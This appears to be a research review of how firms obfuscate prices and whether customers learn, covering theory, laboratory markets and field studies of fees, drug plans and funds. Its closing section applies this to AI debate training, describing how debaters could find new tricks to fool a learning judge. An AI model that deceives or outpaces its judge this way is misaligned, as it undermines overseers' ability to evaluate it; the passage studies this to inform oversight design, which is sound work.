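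Rivals can easily copy a contract term, so Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016), in *Exploitative Innovation*, ask why a firm would pay to develop those new tricks. If firms can cut the main price freely, as hotels can, competition returns the extra income to customers, and a trick that everyone can copy earns its inventor nothing. But a bank cannot easily charge less than zero for an account, because paying people to open one would attract those who take the payment and avoid the fees. When the main price is stuck at zero, every bank keeps the income from a new hidden fee.

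A firm that invents a trick can even benefit when competitors copy it, because copying gives them a reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose four equal banks serve 100 customers with free accounts. An account costs $50 a year to run, is worth $55 to a customer and brings in $60 in hidden fees. A silent bank earns $10 on each of its 25 customers, or $250. A bank that exposes the fees could charge nearly $55 openly, win all 100 customers and earn almost $500, so it would profit from exposing them. Now one bank invents another $20 fee and the rest copy it. Each bank earns $750 if they all stay silent, and a bank that exposed the fees would still earn less than $500. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that an inventor may be eager to share such a trick. Silence is easiest to maintain when the product is worth less to customers than it costs to supply, because a firm that exposed the trick could not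 then sell the product at a profit.

In both explanations, rivals stay silent because exposing the trick would not increase their income. The two debaters in a zero-sum AI debate have no shared interest in silence. A critic may still fail to expose a trick because it cannot find it, or because another objection would persuade the judge more easily.

### When protecting some customers harms others

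A regulator could educate customers if rival firms do not. Kosfeld and Schüwer (2011), in *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education*, extend the hotel model to this case and find that the customers who learn are better off, while everyone else is typically worse off.

For example, suppose that 90 of the hotel's 100 guests are naive. The room costs $82. Naive guests also spend $20 on extras, for a total of $102, while informed guests avoid the extras with effort worth $10, for a total of $92. If a campaign educates 30 of the naive guests, the hotel sells fewer extras and has to raise the room price to $88. The total for the 30 newly educated guests falls to $98, a gain of $4 each. The other 70 guests lose $6 each, because the total rises to $108 for the 60 who are still naive and to $98 for the 10 who were informed from the start. The guests as a group lose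 $300, which is the value of the additional effort spent on avoiding extras. If the campaign had educated 50 guests, only 40 would still be naive. The hotel would then disclose its prices, everyone would pay $100, and nobody would spend effort on avoiding extras.

In the hotel model, as in Carlin and Manso's, education has to be extensive to reduce waste, but the harm is different. A moderate campaign leaves customers paying more on average, which faster learning never does in the basic reset model. This is because the hotel model assumes that naive customers subsidize everyone's main price. When a firm keeps its income from confusion, as the single seller in the reset model does, customers have no subsidy to lose.

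Kosfeld and Schüwer also allow firms to guess which customers are naive. A bank might offer a cheap index fund to customers with a finance degree and an expensive managed fund to the rest. In the published version, *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education* (2017), they conclude that education is more likely to lead banks to sort customers this way than to disclose fully.

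Protection can also fail because a second firm undoes it. In Gu and Wenzel's 2014 model, two firms sell the same product, and confused customers tend to choose the better-known one. That firm always obfuscates as much as it can. The lesser-known firm needs some informed customers, whom it attracts with lower prices, but it also wants enough confusion to keep price competition mild. If the better-known firm attracts 75 percent of confused customers, the lesser-known firm prefers a market in which about 73 percent of customers are confused. In one example, the lesser-known firm can bring the share of confused customers anywhere between 60 and 90 percent. When a new policy lowers this range to between 55 and 85 percent, the firm obfuscates more and keeps the share at about 73 percent.

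This complete offset requires one firm to be much better known than the other. If the better-known firm attracts less than about 62 percent of confused customers, both firms already obfuscate as much as they can, so they cannot react to a policy by obfuscating more. A policy would also work if it were strong enough to push the top of the range below 73 percent. Obfuscation costs the firms nothing in the basic version of the model, which makes the offset easier.

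In *Curbing Obfuscation*, Gu and Wenzel (2020) change one assumption so that customers refuse to buy an offer they do not understand. A firm that obfuscates then loses customers to its clearer rival, but it may still obfuscate because a rival with customers of its own has less reason to cut prices. Helping customers understand offers can make them less careful, so that each additional bit of obfuscation confuses more of them than before. If this effect is strong enough, more customers end up confused and customers as a whole are worse off. (The accepted manuscript's Proposition 2 lists this case as a gain, but its formulas and the following discussion show a loss.) Making obfuscation more costly for firms always reduces it in this model. A limit on obfuscation could fail in the 2014 model because the lesser-known firm was still below the limit and could add more at no cost. Gu and Wenzel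 find that with more than two firms, customers are better off and policies tend to work better, which supports Carlin and Manso's view of competition.

Firms in the 2020 model choose their level of obfuscation only once, so customers who learn to see through it never face a new attempt to confuse them. The same is true of *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022), which models company reports. Unlike in the other models, complexity can also be useful, because a manager sometimes needs technical detail to explain a promising product. Managers with very good news write complex reports to inform, those with very bad news write them to obscure, and those in between write simple ones. All investors can see that a report is complex, but only sophisticated ones can tell whether it is meant to inform or obscure. In one possible outcome, share prices rise on average after a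 complex report, so an investor who took complexity as a sign of bad news would usually be wrong.

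## Laboratory markets: whether buyers learn while sellers add complexity

Most of the models discussed so far either assume how fast customers learn or let firms choose their tactics only once. In a laboratory market, economists can watch both sides learn. They pay volunteers to trade imaginary products over many rounds and let the sellers decide how hard their offers are to understand. Because they know which offer is best, they can count how often buyers choose a worse one.

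The offers usually change each round, so knowing last round's best choice doesn't help in the next one. Buyers can improve only in general ways, such as by doing arithmetic faster or becoming more suspicious of complicated offers.

### How the sellers confuse buyers

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes an experiment in which 294 participants played 30 rounds in pairs that changed every round. One member of each pair, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose a report length from 1 to 20. If the length was 1, the other member, the receiver, saw the secret number. If the report was longer, the receiver saw a table of numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number, and had 60 seconds to guess the total without paper or a calculator. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses. Senders could not lie,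 but they could make a low number harder to work out by choosing a longer report.

Senders with a 1 or a 2 used at least 15 numbers in their reports in more than 72 percent of cases, and many senders with middling numbers did the same. This worked because receivers guessed too high. In theory it should not work. A sender with a 10 has every reason to report it simply, so receivers should assume that a sender with a long report has a lower number. A sender with a 9 then also does better with a simple report, and so on down to 2.

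In *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett 2024), a report for the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, two sellers offered identical objects to two buyers. In some rounds, each seller could split the price into up to 8 or 16 parts, which buyers had to add up. A price of 360 tokens could appear as 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. Each of the 216 students played 12 rounds with single prices, 12 with up to 8 parts and 12 with up to 16, in an order that varied between sessions. Buyers chose the more expensive object 1.2 percent of the time with single prices, 12.3 percent with up to 8 parts and 17.8 percent with up to 16. The average price they paid also rose with the number of parts allowed, from 159 to 236 to 272 tokens.

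In Kalayci and Potters (2011), *Buyer confusion and market prices*, sellers could make their product's quality harder to work out by giving it more attributes, from one to five. Buyers had 15 seconds to calculate a weighted sum of the attributes and subtract the price. For example, a buyer might compare a product with a single attribute worth 73, at a price of 45, with one whose five attributes were 0, 4, 4, 11 and 36, with weights from 5 down to 1, at a price of 50. The second is better, by 36 points to 28. Sixteen human buyers traded with 16 sellers for 30 rounds, and another 16 sellers faced computerized buyers that never made mistakes.

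Fehr and Wu (2021), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, ran the experiment that most closely resembled online shopping. Their 272 participants traded for 20 rounds in markets of six sellers and ten buyers. Each seller offered a phone at a visible base price and could add up to six extra features, each with its own value and price. Buyers could not refuse these features, had to click to see each one, and lost a little money for every second they spent shopping.

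### Whether buyers make fewer mistakes

| Experiment | What buyers learned after each round | Buyers' mistakes over time | Sellers' complexity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The secret number, report length, their guess and their earnings | Average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten | Rose for the lowest numbers, fell for high ones |
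| Beckett | Both sellers' full prices, who bought what and their earnings | No clear change with up to 8 parts; rose by about 0.8 percentage points a round with up to 16 | Fell slightly |
| Kalayci and Potters | Both prices, their own choice and their earnings | About 30 percent of choices, with little improvement after round 5 | Fell slightly |
| Fehr and Wu | Only their earnings and the cost of their time | Steady when the extras were useful | Stayed high with useful extras; fell in half the markets with useless ones |

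Only Jin and colleagues measured a clear improvement, and even there, receivers' average error on long reports fell by just about a fifth. Some of the remaining error came from receivers who ran out of time, because the computer then entered a random guess for them. Without those cases, the error fell by about a quarter, from 1.02 to 0.75.

The mistake rate rose in Beckett's hardest market, but buyers did not necessarily get worse. Buyers made more mistakes when the two sellers' prices were close together, and each of those mistakes cost them less. Beckett also points out that buyers may have improved at about the same rate as sellers learned to confuse them, which would keep mistakes roughly constant. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because participants gained experience as buyers and sellers at the same time.

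Buyers' results look better when measured by prices. When the extras in Fehr and Wu's markets were useful, buyers at first received 11 percent of the total gains from trade, but their share later settled at about 68 percent. Almost all of this improvement came from sellers cutting their base prices to attract customers. Buyers lost about 12 percent of the gains by failing to find the best phone, and this loss did not shrink over the 20 rounds. Someone looking only at prices could easily have concluded that buyers had learned to compare phones.

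### Why feedback helps so little

Kalayci and Potters told buyers their earnings but not what the other product would have earned them, so a buyer could make a mistake in every round without finding out. Fehr and Wu's buyers had the same problem. But poor feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because Beckett's buyers saw both total prices after every purchase and did not clearly improve.

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by running extra sessions in which 66 people received none after each round. Their average error on long reports was 1.16, compared with 1.13 for people who received feedback, and the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison covers whole sessions, so it could miss a small advantage that appeared only in the later rounds. Senders made 38 percent of their reports long with feedback and 28 percent without it, so feedback may have taught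 the senders more than the receivers.

Receivers did learn that long reports were bad news. At the end, Jin and colleagues asked participants for the average secret number behind the longest reports, those with 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5, lower than the true figure of 3.6. Yet when the same people faced individual reports of that length during the game, they guessed 4.2 on average, which was too high.

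Jin and colleagues attribute much of this gap to overconfidence. Senders rarely hide a 7, so a receiver who adds up a long report and gets 7 should suspect an error, but one who trusts their own arithmetic guesses 7 anyway. About a third of the 160 people who took a test with four such sums overestimated how many they had solved. Jin and colleagues also gave 70 people further sums and told them exactly how often each total occurred. These people overestimated the two lowest numbers by about a third less than in the game, but with so few people this could have been chance. Knowing the senders' habits may therefore help somewhat, but it did not remove the error.

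Feedback can work better against a simpler tactic, withholding the number altogether. In an earlier experiment by the same three economists, senders could do this, and immediate, repeated feedback was crucial in teaching receivers to treat silence as bad news. Unlike silence, which receivers cannot misread, a long sum leaves them with an answer that feels reliable, and knowing that the last answer was wrong does not make the next sum easier.

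### How sellers respond to better buyers

In most of these markets, complexity stayed level or fell over the rounds. It should have risen if sellers added complexity whenever buyers improved. One reason it didn't may be that complexity cost sellers nothing and was available from the start. Beckett's sellers began close to the maximum the rules allowed, so they had little room to add more.

Sellers instead became more selective. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders whose number was 1 lengthened their reports from an average of 14.5 numbers in the first ten rounds to 16.0 in the last ten, while senders whose number was 10 shortened theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. Fehr and Wu's sellers put the most attractive extras at the top of the list and the worst at the bottom, where many buyers never looked. Beckett estimated from buyers' choices that the most profitable reply to a rival's low price was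 often a higher price in a more confusing form.

In a second experiment, Beckett found that buyers made mistakes 9.9 percent of the time with two sellers and 20.1 percent with four, perhaps because they had more offers to compare. But competition limited the cost of those mistakes. Complex pricing raised the prices buyers paid by about 69 percent with two sellers and by about 38 percent with four. These results support Carlin and Manso's view that competition helps customers and their warning that it can make offers harder to compare.

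Some experimenters replace the buyers with a computer program. This rules out learning by buyers, but it lets the experimenters set how capable the buyers are and watch how sellers react. *Putting on a tight leash and levelling playing field* (Gu and Wenzel, 2015) uses this method to test policies against obfuscation in a market where one seller is better known than the other. When a policy made obfuscation less effective, the lesser-known seller sometimes obfuscated more. Buyers were still better off, whereas in Gu and Wenzel's 2014 model the sellers' response can cancel out the policy's whole benefit.

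Sellers can also make comparison difficult by presenting the same product in different formats, such as a price per month and a price per use. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2011), in *Do Consumers Prefer Offers That Are Easy to Compare?*, start from the theory that if some customers consider only offers that are easy to compare, sellers should adopt a common format to win them. *Choosing whether to compete* reports a market experiment in which this prediction could fail. It defines savvy customers as those who buy the cheapest of the products that share a format. When there were many savvy customers and sellers could observe each other's decisions, sellers were unlikely to adopt the same format, and adding more savvy customers raised average prices.

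The proposed explanation is tacit collusion, in which sellers avoid competing without agreeing to do so. Sellers who share a format tend to end up in a price war over the savvy customers, so sellers who can watch each other do better by keeping their formats different. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017) also found that tacit cooperation kept formats different and prices high. The basic Carlin–Manso model has only one seller, so it cannot include collusion.

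### Whether learning carries over to a new trick

None of these experimenters taught buyers to handle one kind of complexity and then tested them on a different kind. Beckett's design comes closest, because participants met the three levels of complexity in varying orders. If practice with 8 parts had prepared people for 16, they should have made fewer mistakes when the hardest market came later. They made fewer when it came second than when it came first, but the mistake rate rose again when it came third. In markets with up to 8 parts, the order made no significant difference. Even a clear benefit would have been weak evidence that learning carries over to a different kind of complexity, since adding 16 numbers takes the same skill as adding 8.

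The most promising sign of transferable learning comes from the markets in which Fehr and Wu made extras cost sellers exactly as much as they were worth to buyers, so sellers had no reason to add them except to confuse buyers. In three of these six markets, buyers began to avoid phones with many extras, even when those phones were as good a deal as simpler ones. Sellers then simplified their products, and buyers ended up with almost all the gains from trade, even though they received the least feedback of any buyers in the four experiments.

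Avoiding complicated offers should also work against a trick the buyer has never seen, because it does not require understanding the trick. But the rule did not take hold in the other three markets, where sellers went on earning about as much from confusion as they did with useful extras. Where the extras were useful, buyers did not avoid complexity, and the rule would have misled them, because the phones with more extras were typically better.

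A plain summary helped buyers much faster than experience did. After the 20 rounds, Fehr and Wu had the same people trade again while the computer displayed the overall value of every phone. Buyers received 83 percent of the gains from trade in the first round with this display and 94 percent by the third. In a real market, however, the seller may be the only one with the information needed to calculate such a summary.

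Sellers in all these experiments could lengthen a sum or add a feature, but they could not invent a new kind of fee or a misleading description. Buyers knew from the first round how sellers might try to confuse them, and many of their mistakes came from impatience or from doing arithmetic under time pressure. A customer who has never heard of a hidden fee has a different problem, which may disappear for good once somebody points the fee out. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how fast people discover a new trick, or how fast a seller would replace it.

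The experiments also lacked much of what helps real customers. Kalayci and Potters's sessions lasted about 75 minutes and Fehr and Wu's about two and a half hours, while a bank customer may have years to notice a bad account. Real customers can use a calculator, ask a friend or check a comparison website. They can also remember which company misled them, whereas the sellers in these markets were anonymous. But the participants were mostly young students concentrating on a single task, and customers with less time or less practice with numbers might do worse.

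## Field data: whether customers learn while products keep changing

Customers outside the laboratory have years to learn, and their mistakes cost them real money. Economists can track these customers through card statements, insurance claims and fund documents, and can often calculate which choice would have been cheapest. But firms decide when products change, and card statements do not show what customers know.

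### Credit cards: learning to avoid fees, then forgetting

*Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) tracks three fees on about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank from January 2002 to December 2004: $30 or $35 for a late payment, the same for exceeding the credit limit, and 3 percent (at least $5) for a cash withdrawal. New cardholders paid about $14 a month in these fees, and the amount fell by about 75 percent over four years.

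| Share of cardholders paying each fee in a given month | New account | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash withdrawal | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Over the limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

Cardholders seem to have learned to avoid fees mostly by paying them. A cardholder who paid a late fee last month was about 40 percent less likely than average to pay one this month. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this effect weakened by 10 to 20 percent each month, which would leave between 7 and 28 percent of it after a year.

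Customers in Carlin and Manso's model don't forget what they have learned, but some of this bank's customers did, and they became careless again without the bank changing anything. A firm in that position loses less income to customers' learning, so it has less reason to pay for a reset.

Some groups learned much faster than others. For late fees, middle-aged cardholders made half of their eventual improvement in about six months, older ones in eight and younger ones in twelve. These times correspond to a learning speed λ of about 0.7 to 1.4 a year in the reset model, compared with 1 in the worked example. High-income cardholders learned more than twice as fast as low-income ones and also remembered for longer. The effect of a fee took nearly six months to fade by half for high-income cardholders and just over two months for low-income ones.

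The laboratory experiments could not show whether learning carries over to a new kind of trick, but in the card data very little did. Paying one type of fee reduced the chance of paying a different type the next month by only 4 to 10 percent, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that learning was "narrowly domain-specific." A bank that invented a fourth fee could therefore expect to collect it from people who had already learned to avoid the other three. The limited carryover may partly reflect the different habits needed to avoid each fee, since setting a reminder to pay on time does not reduce a customer's need for cash.

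Agarwal and colleagues had no direct measure of what cardholders knew, and they call their results "suggestive correlations." They checked several other explanations. Credit scores and spending hardly changed with the age of the account, so new customers were probably not just going through a difficult period. Moving house raised the chance of a fee by only 1 or 2 percent, and people who paid fees did not stop using the card. In the month after a late fee, cardholders were especially likely to pay more than two weeks early, as one would expect if the fee had reminded them. However, the statements are more than twenty years old, and customers who now pay automatically or get phone alerts may learn and forget at different rates.

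### Medicare drug plans: why two groups of economists disagree

The bank's customers faced the same three types of fee throughout, whereas Americans who buy drug insurance through Medicare face products that change every year. Medicare is the public health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, and private insurers have sold drug coverage through Medicare Part D since 2006. In Part D's first five years, an enrollee could choose from about 50 plans on average. Insurers can change the premium and the coverage each year, and anyone who does nothing stays in their old plan.

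Economists usually judge these choices by overspending, which is what a person paid in premiums and at the pharmacy minus what the same drugs would have cost under the cheapest available plan.

Ketcham, Lucarelli and colleagues (2011), in *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D*, found that enrollees' choices improved rapidly. They followed 71,399 people in plans that a single company sold or administered. Average overspending fell by $298, or 55 percent, between 2006 and 2007, and 81 percent of the sample overspent less. People who had overspent most reduced their overspending most, often by switching plans. People aged 85 and over improved more than younger enrollees, and people who had just started taking medication for Alzheimer's disease improved more than average. Ketcham and colleagues suggest that relatives, health workers and online tools helped them. If so, part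 of the improvement came from this help rather than from people's own ability to compare plans.

Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance*, came to the opposite conclusion. They used government records covering 20 percent of Part D enrollees from 2006 to 2009 and left out people with low-income subsidies or employer coverage. The table shows their estimates of average overspending in dollars per person.

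| Comparison | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cheapest plan, using actual drug costs | 351 | 277 | 308 | 373 |
| With the cheapest plan, using costs predicted from early claims | 262 | 176 | 231 | 313 |
| With the second-cheapest plan, using actual drug costs | 173 | 198 | 245 | 314 |

In the first row, people appear to have learned a good deal between 2006 and 2007, but in the last row the same people did worse every year. The rows differ because of one very cheap plan that was on sale in 2006 and left the market in 2007. Almost nobody had chosen it, so measured overspending fell when it left, without anyone making a better choice.

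Abaluck and Gruber could not reproduce the large improvement in their own data and suspect that the earlier sample was unusual. It contained only one company's plans, none of which covered the "donut hole," a range of yearly spending in which the standard plan paid nothing. Abaluck and Gruber had previously found that people chose particularly badly when such coverage was available. In the earlier sample, 54 percent of people switched plans, compared with around a tenth of enrollees in a typical year. Ketcham and colleagues had warned that their data came from one firm. They estimated that about 15 percent of the improvement occurred because the plans in their sample had become better value compared with the rest of the market.

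The two sides also mean different things by a better choice. If a woman stays in a plan that costs her $1,000 a year while the cheapest alternative falls from $900 to $700, her overspending triples, although she is no more confused than before. Abaluck and Gruber therefore built a statistical model to separate changes in the plans on offer from changes in how people choose among a fixed set of plans. They found that individuals learned little over time and that new groups of enrollees chose little better than earlier ones. The loss grew mostly because premiums and drug costs changed and people did not respond. Inertia explained about a third of the loss, and people who actively chose a plan still gave premiums too much weight compared with what they would pay at the pharmacy.

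These estimates depend on how one treats brand loyalty and plan quality. If people stay with a familiar insurer for good reasons that the data do not capture, such as helpful staff, they are not making a mistake. When Abaluck and Gruber counted every brand preference as a real benefit, the loss was 60 percent smaller. They also attribute the apparent improvement in 2007 partly to people moving to cheaper plans with lower quality ratings, which saves money but may not be a better choice. Ketcham (2014), in *Modeling and Evaluating Consumers' Prescription Drug Plans Choices in Medicare Part D*, examines whether people who could have saved $292 to $520 a year were confused or chose to pay for better service and protection against risk.

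*Paying Attention or Paying Too Much in Medicare Part D* (Ketcham, Lucarelli and Powers, 2015) also used a 20 percent sample, so one company's unusual plans cannot explain its findings. Overspending in 2010 was still below its level in 2006 and 2007. Each year, about 11 percent of people who were enrolled for two full years in a row switched plans, and this rate did not decline after 2008. Adding plans to the menu made people more likely to switch unless the new plans were expensive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a long menu stops people from switching.

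But one of their results is evidence against the idea that people learned from experience. In 2008 to 2010, people reacted more strongly to a very expensive plan than they had in 2007, yet each additional month of their own experience made them less responsive to costs. Something other than experience must explain the stronger reaction, perhaps improvements in the advice and comparison tools available to everyone.

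Many people corrected expensive first choices, but there is little sign that they got better at comparing plans afterward. Overspending rose between 2007 and 2009 because the plans changed and most people did not react. This is the closest these field studies come to showing that products changed faster than customers learned. It does not show obfuscation, because insurers may change a plan for ordinary reasons such as higher drug prices.

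### Insurers that start cheap and raise the price later

Insurers that know most customers will stay can attract them with a low premium and raise it afterwards. *Consumer Inertia and Firm Pricing in the Medicare Part D Prescription Drug Insurance Exchange* (Ericson, 2014) found that insurers followed this pattern, raising premiums on existing plans and introducing cheaper new ones. By 2010, older plans cost about 10 percent more than comparable new plans. This closely resembles the old savings account at Capital One and the slowly rising fee in Carlin and Manso's fund example.

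*The Impact of Consumer Inattention on Insurer Pricing* estimates that if every customer paid attention, insurers would have to charge less. Over three years, the average customer could save $1,050, and the government, which subsidizes the plans, could save $1.3 billion. Both figures come from a model of a market in which every customer is attentive, and nobody has observed such a market.

Insurers could profit in this way even if every customer understood the plans, as long as switching was enough of a nuisance. But in the reset model, a firm can profit only from customers who don't know which product is best. The two explanations call for different remedies, because giving customers more information won't help if they already understand the plans.

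An experiment by Kling and colleagues, which Abaluck and Gruber summarize, suggests that ignorance is at least part of the problem. The researchers told enrollees what each available plan would cost them, based on the drugs they had bought the year before. People who received this information were more likely to switch plans and ended up with lower costs.

*Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?* lists other obstacles, including paperwork, low trust and people not noticing what they could gain. It also proposes having people choose a plan every five years instead of every year. That would spare them four rounds of comparison, but it would protect them only if insurers also had to keep their terms stable between choices. Otherwise an insurer could raise its premium in the second year, and customers could not leave until the sixth.

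### Whether financial products became more complex

Medicare limits how drug plans can be designed. European banks had far more freedom in designing retail structured products, investments whose return depends on a formula linked to something like a share index. In 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole sold one called Jayanne 4, which collected more than €2 billion. Its return depended partly on the worst performer among four share indexes and partly on the average of readings taken every six months. After eight years, investors had earned less than 2 percent a year.

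Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, analyzed the formulas of 53,541 such products from 16 countries. They wrote a program that counted the features in each formula and the scenarios that could affect the return, and measured the length of the description. Complexity rose by more than 15 percent between 2002 and 2010, even after they adjusted for changes in the mix of countries, sellers, maturities and underlying assets. The average formula had 2.5 features, so a 15 percent increase is less than half a feature per product.

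More complex products were also more profitable for the bank because they carried higher hidden markups. Célérier and Vallée calculated the markup on 141 products by comparing the price investors paid with what it would cost a bank to hedge each one. The markup averaged 0.76 percent a year. The more complex products later performed worse for investors. Savings banks, whose customers tend to have lower incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did.

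Célérier and Vallée argue that banks made products more complex so that they could advertise high returns. The advertised figure was the return in the best possible case, which averaged 8.2 percent among the products that paid a fixed rate. When interest rates were low, a bank could only offer such a figure by adding conditions and risks to the formula, and complexity rose most at those times. Under this explanation, complexity would have risen even if investors had not learned to see through simpler products.

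Investors also had little chance to learn. A product lasted 4.2 years on average, and buyers usually found out how it had performed only at the end. By then the bank had long stopped selling it, because each product was on sale for only about four to eight weeks. Knowing that one formula had been a bad deal did little to help investors judge the next, unless they drew a general lesson such as avoiding complicated formulas. Constant replacement makes specific knowledge useless, as a reset does, but it happens automatically with any investment that has a fixed end date.

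American index funds are a cleaner test of whether complexity accompanies high prices, because funds that track the same index are nearly identical. *Obfuscation in Mutual Funds* (deHaan, Song and colleagues, 2020) studied 38 funds that tracked the S&P 500 index of large American companies between 1994 and 2017. In 2019, a fund from Schwab and one from Deutsche both earned about 31.5 percent before fees. An investor who put in $10,000 for one year would have paid Schwab $2 and Deutsche between $232 and $506, depending on the share class. Schwab described its fund's goal in 14 words and Deutsche in 60.

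The same pattern held across the sample. Funds with higher fees had documents that were harder to read, had more share classes and types of fee, and put more effort into marketing. deHaan and colleagues estimate that retail investors paid $358 million more than necessary in 2017 alone by holding expensive versions of the same fund. The study compared funds with each other within each year, so it does not show whether a fund became more complex as its investors learned.

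### What firms did when regulators helped customers

deHaan and colleagues studied what happened after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, introduced two rules in 2009 to make fund documents easier to read. Vereckey, in *Study finds mutual fund disclosures are unnecessarily complex*, reports that the funds with the most complex documents simplified them more than other funds did. This suggests that at least some of the earlier complexity was a choice, although extreme cases tend to move back towards the average anyway.

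Clearer documents do not guarantee lower prices. In several of the theoretical models, firms respond to better-informed customers by raising another price, and Grubb and Osborne (2015) predicted this in *Cellular Service Demand*. American mobile carriers had agreed to alert customers who used up their monthly allowance of calls. Grubb and Osborne used past phone bills to estimate how customers chose plans and made calls, then modeled how carriers would change their prices in response to the alerts. In the model, the alerts helped customers avoid extra charges, but carriers made up the loss with higher monthly fees, leaving the average customer worse off.

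Banks had warned of the same thing when Congress restricted late fees and over-limit fees on credit cards in 2009. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, tested the warning with data on more than 150 million accounts. They compared consumer cards with small-business cards, to which the limits did not apply, before and after the law took effect. The limits reduced borrowing costs by 1.7 percent of the average balance a year, or $17 for someone who owed $1,000. For people with the lowest credit scores, the reduction was more than 5.5 percent. The researchers found no evidence that banks raised interest charges to make up for the lost fees.

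The credit card study is stronger evidence of how firms behave, because it records what banks did, while Grubb and Osborne calculated what carriers would do if they maximized profit. But the markets themselves may also differ. Firms have to pass their income from hidden charges on to customers only if they compete hard on the main price, and Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues think competition among card issuers was limited. They also finished this draft within five years of the law, so they could not have observed any replacement fees that banks introduced later.

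The policies also differed in how they work. An alert makes customers learn faster, whereas a limit on fees reduces what the firm can earn from those who never learn. In Carlin and Manso's model, only the limit on fees is sure to make resets rarer. In the earlier worked example, a limit that cut the firm's yearly income per uninformed customer from 15 to 12 would end resets altogether. Each informed customer would still bring in 10, so the firm would not have to lose money on anyone.

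### Intent to confuse, and a prediction still to test

None of these economists could observe why a firm made its product hard to understand. Chloe Xie, who worked on the index fund study, told Vereckey that its findings do not "make the very strong causal claim that this was done intentionally." Fund companies may copy successful competitors. deHaan and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian's old argument that profitable strategies can spread through trial and imitation without anyone planning them.

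Customers are affected in much the same way whether a firm planned a confusing fee schedule or copied it from rivals. The distinction matters for the reset model, in which the firm knows how much its customers have learned and times its changes accordingly. A firm that copies its rivals might change its products often and at moments unrelated to what customers know.

None of the field studies described here tests Carlin and Manso's prediction about price differences and the frequency of product changes. deHaan and colleagues tested Carlin's earlier model of price complexity and deliberately studied only one type of fund. Célérier and Vallée tracked new products over time but did not compare the number of new products with the spread of prices.

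A test would have to count fund launches, closures and fee changes in many types of fund, but a correlation between these resets and the spread of prices would not be enough to show that price differences affect firms' decisions. A type whose funds differ more in substance would naturally have both more launches and more varied prices. Each reset can also widen the spread of prices by itself, because it typically adds a fund with a new fee or changes an existing fee.

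The timing of changes would be more revealing. A bank's records could show whether it introduced new fees when its customers had mostly learned to avoid the old ones, and whether it waited longer where they learned slowly or forgot quickly. Agarwal and colleagues had data on how customers learned and forgot, but not on when and why the bank made its decisions. Firms usually keep that information private unless a regulator or a court obtains it.

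## Theory of repeated debate: which confusions a judge can learn to see through

Developers who train AI systems through debate can record every argument, verdict and change of tactic, which the economists in the field studies could not see. The developers can use Carlin and Manso's model as a guide to what to look for in those records, although it applies to debate only by analogy.

| Market model | Closest equivalent in debate training |
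|---|---|
| Learning speed, λ | How fast the judge improves |
| Cost of a reset, c | The training a debater needs to find a new trick |
| Share of experts, x₀ | The share of arguments the judge can check unaided |
| Sophisticated share | The share of arguments the judge currently assesses correctly |
| Reset | A trick to which old defenses do not transfer |

If debaters needed far less training to find a new trick than the judge needed to recognize it, the judge might stay about as easy to fool as at the start, as in the market model when resets are cheap. Unlike the firm, though, debaters do not plan their resets. The training algorithm reinforces whatever won, so a new trick can appear long before the old one stops working.

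Debate differs from the market mainly because a debater's opponent gains by exposing a trick, while rival firms often have a reason to keep quiet. In the market model's worked example, where λ and c both equal 1, resets would be unprofitable if a rival immediately exposed each new trick to three out of five confused customers.

This protection works only if the opponent can find the trick and the judge can follow the opponent's explanation of it. If so, the judge doesn't need to have seen the trick before. Otherwise the judge has to rely on what it learned from earlier debates.

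### How often debaters can fool a judge that learns

Online learning theory studies learners who answer questions one at a time and find out after each answer whether they were right. Many of its results hold even if an adversary chooses the questions, so the theory suits debates in which the debaters adapt to the judge.

Suppose a judge looks for ten warning signs, such as an appeal to authority or a word used in two senses. Some of these signs reliably mark a bad argument and the rest are irrelevant, but the judge does not know which are which. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of reliable signs, and each list gives the judge a candidate rule for rejecting any argument that shows a sign on it. One of these rules is correct.

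The judge applies every remaining rule to the argument and goes with the majority answer. After each debate, the judge learns whether the argument was sound and drops every rule that gave the wrong answer. Whenever the judge makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so if the judge starts with N rules, at most N/2ᵐ remain after m mistakes. The correct rule is never dropped, so N/2ᵐ cannot fall below 1, and the judge makes at most log₂ N mistakes. That is 10 mistakes for 1,024 rules and 19 for a million.

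This limit applies to the judge's total number of mistakes, whether there are a hundred debates or a million. The mistakes can happen at any point, so a long run without errors does not prove that the judge has finished learning. But each time the debaters succeed, the judge permanently eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, whereas each reset in the market model restores the same ignorance.

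A true reset would have to change which rule is correct. A judge could respond by going back to all 1,024 rules whenever none fits the record. It would then make at most 11 mistakes per change, so its total could keep growing as long as the resets continued.

### When the list of tricks has no end

Counting rules does not help if there are infinitely many of them. In the 1980s the computer scientist Nick Littlestone introduced a measure that covers this case, now called the Littlestone dimension. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner while keeping all the revealed answers consistent with at least one rule. A learner with the best strategy never makes more mistakes than this. For a finite set of N rules, the dimension is at most log₂ N.

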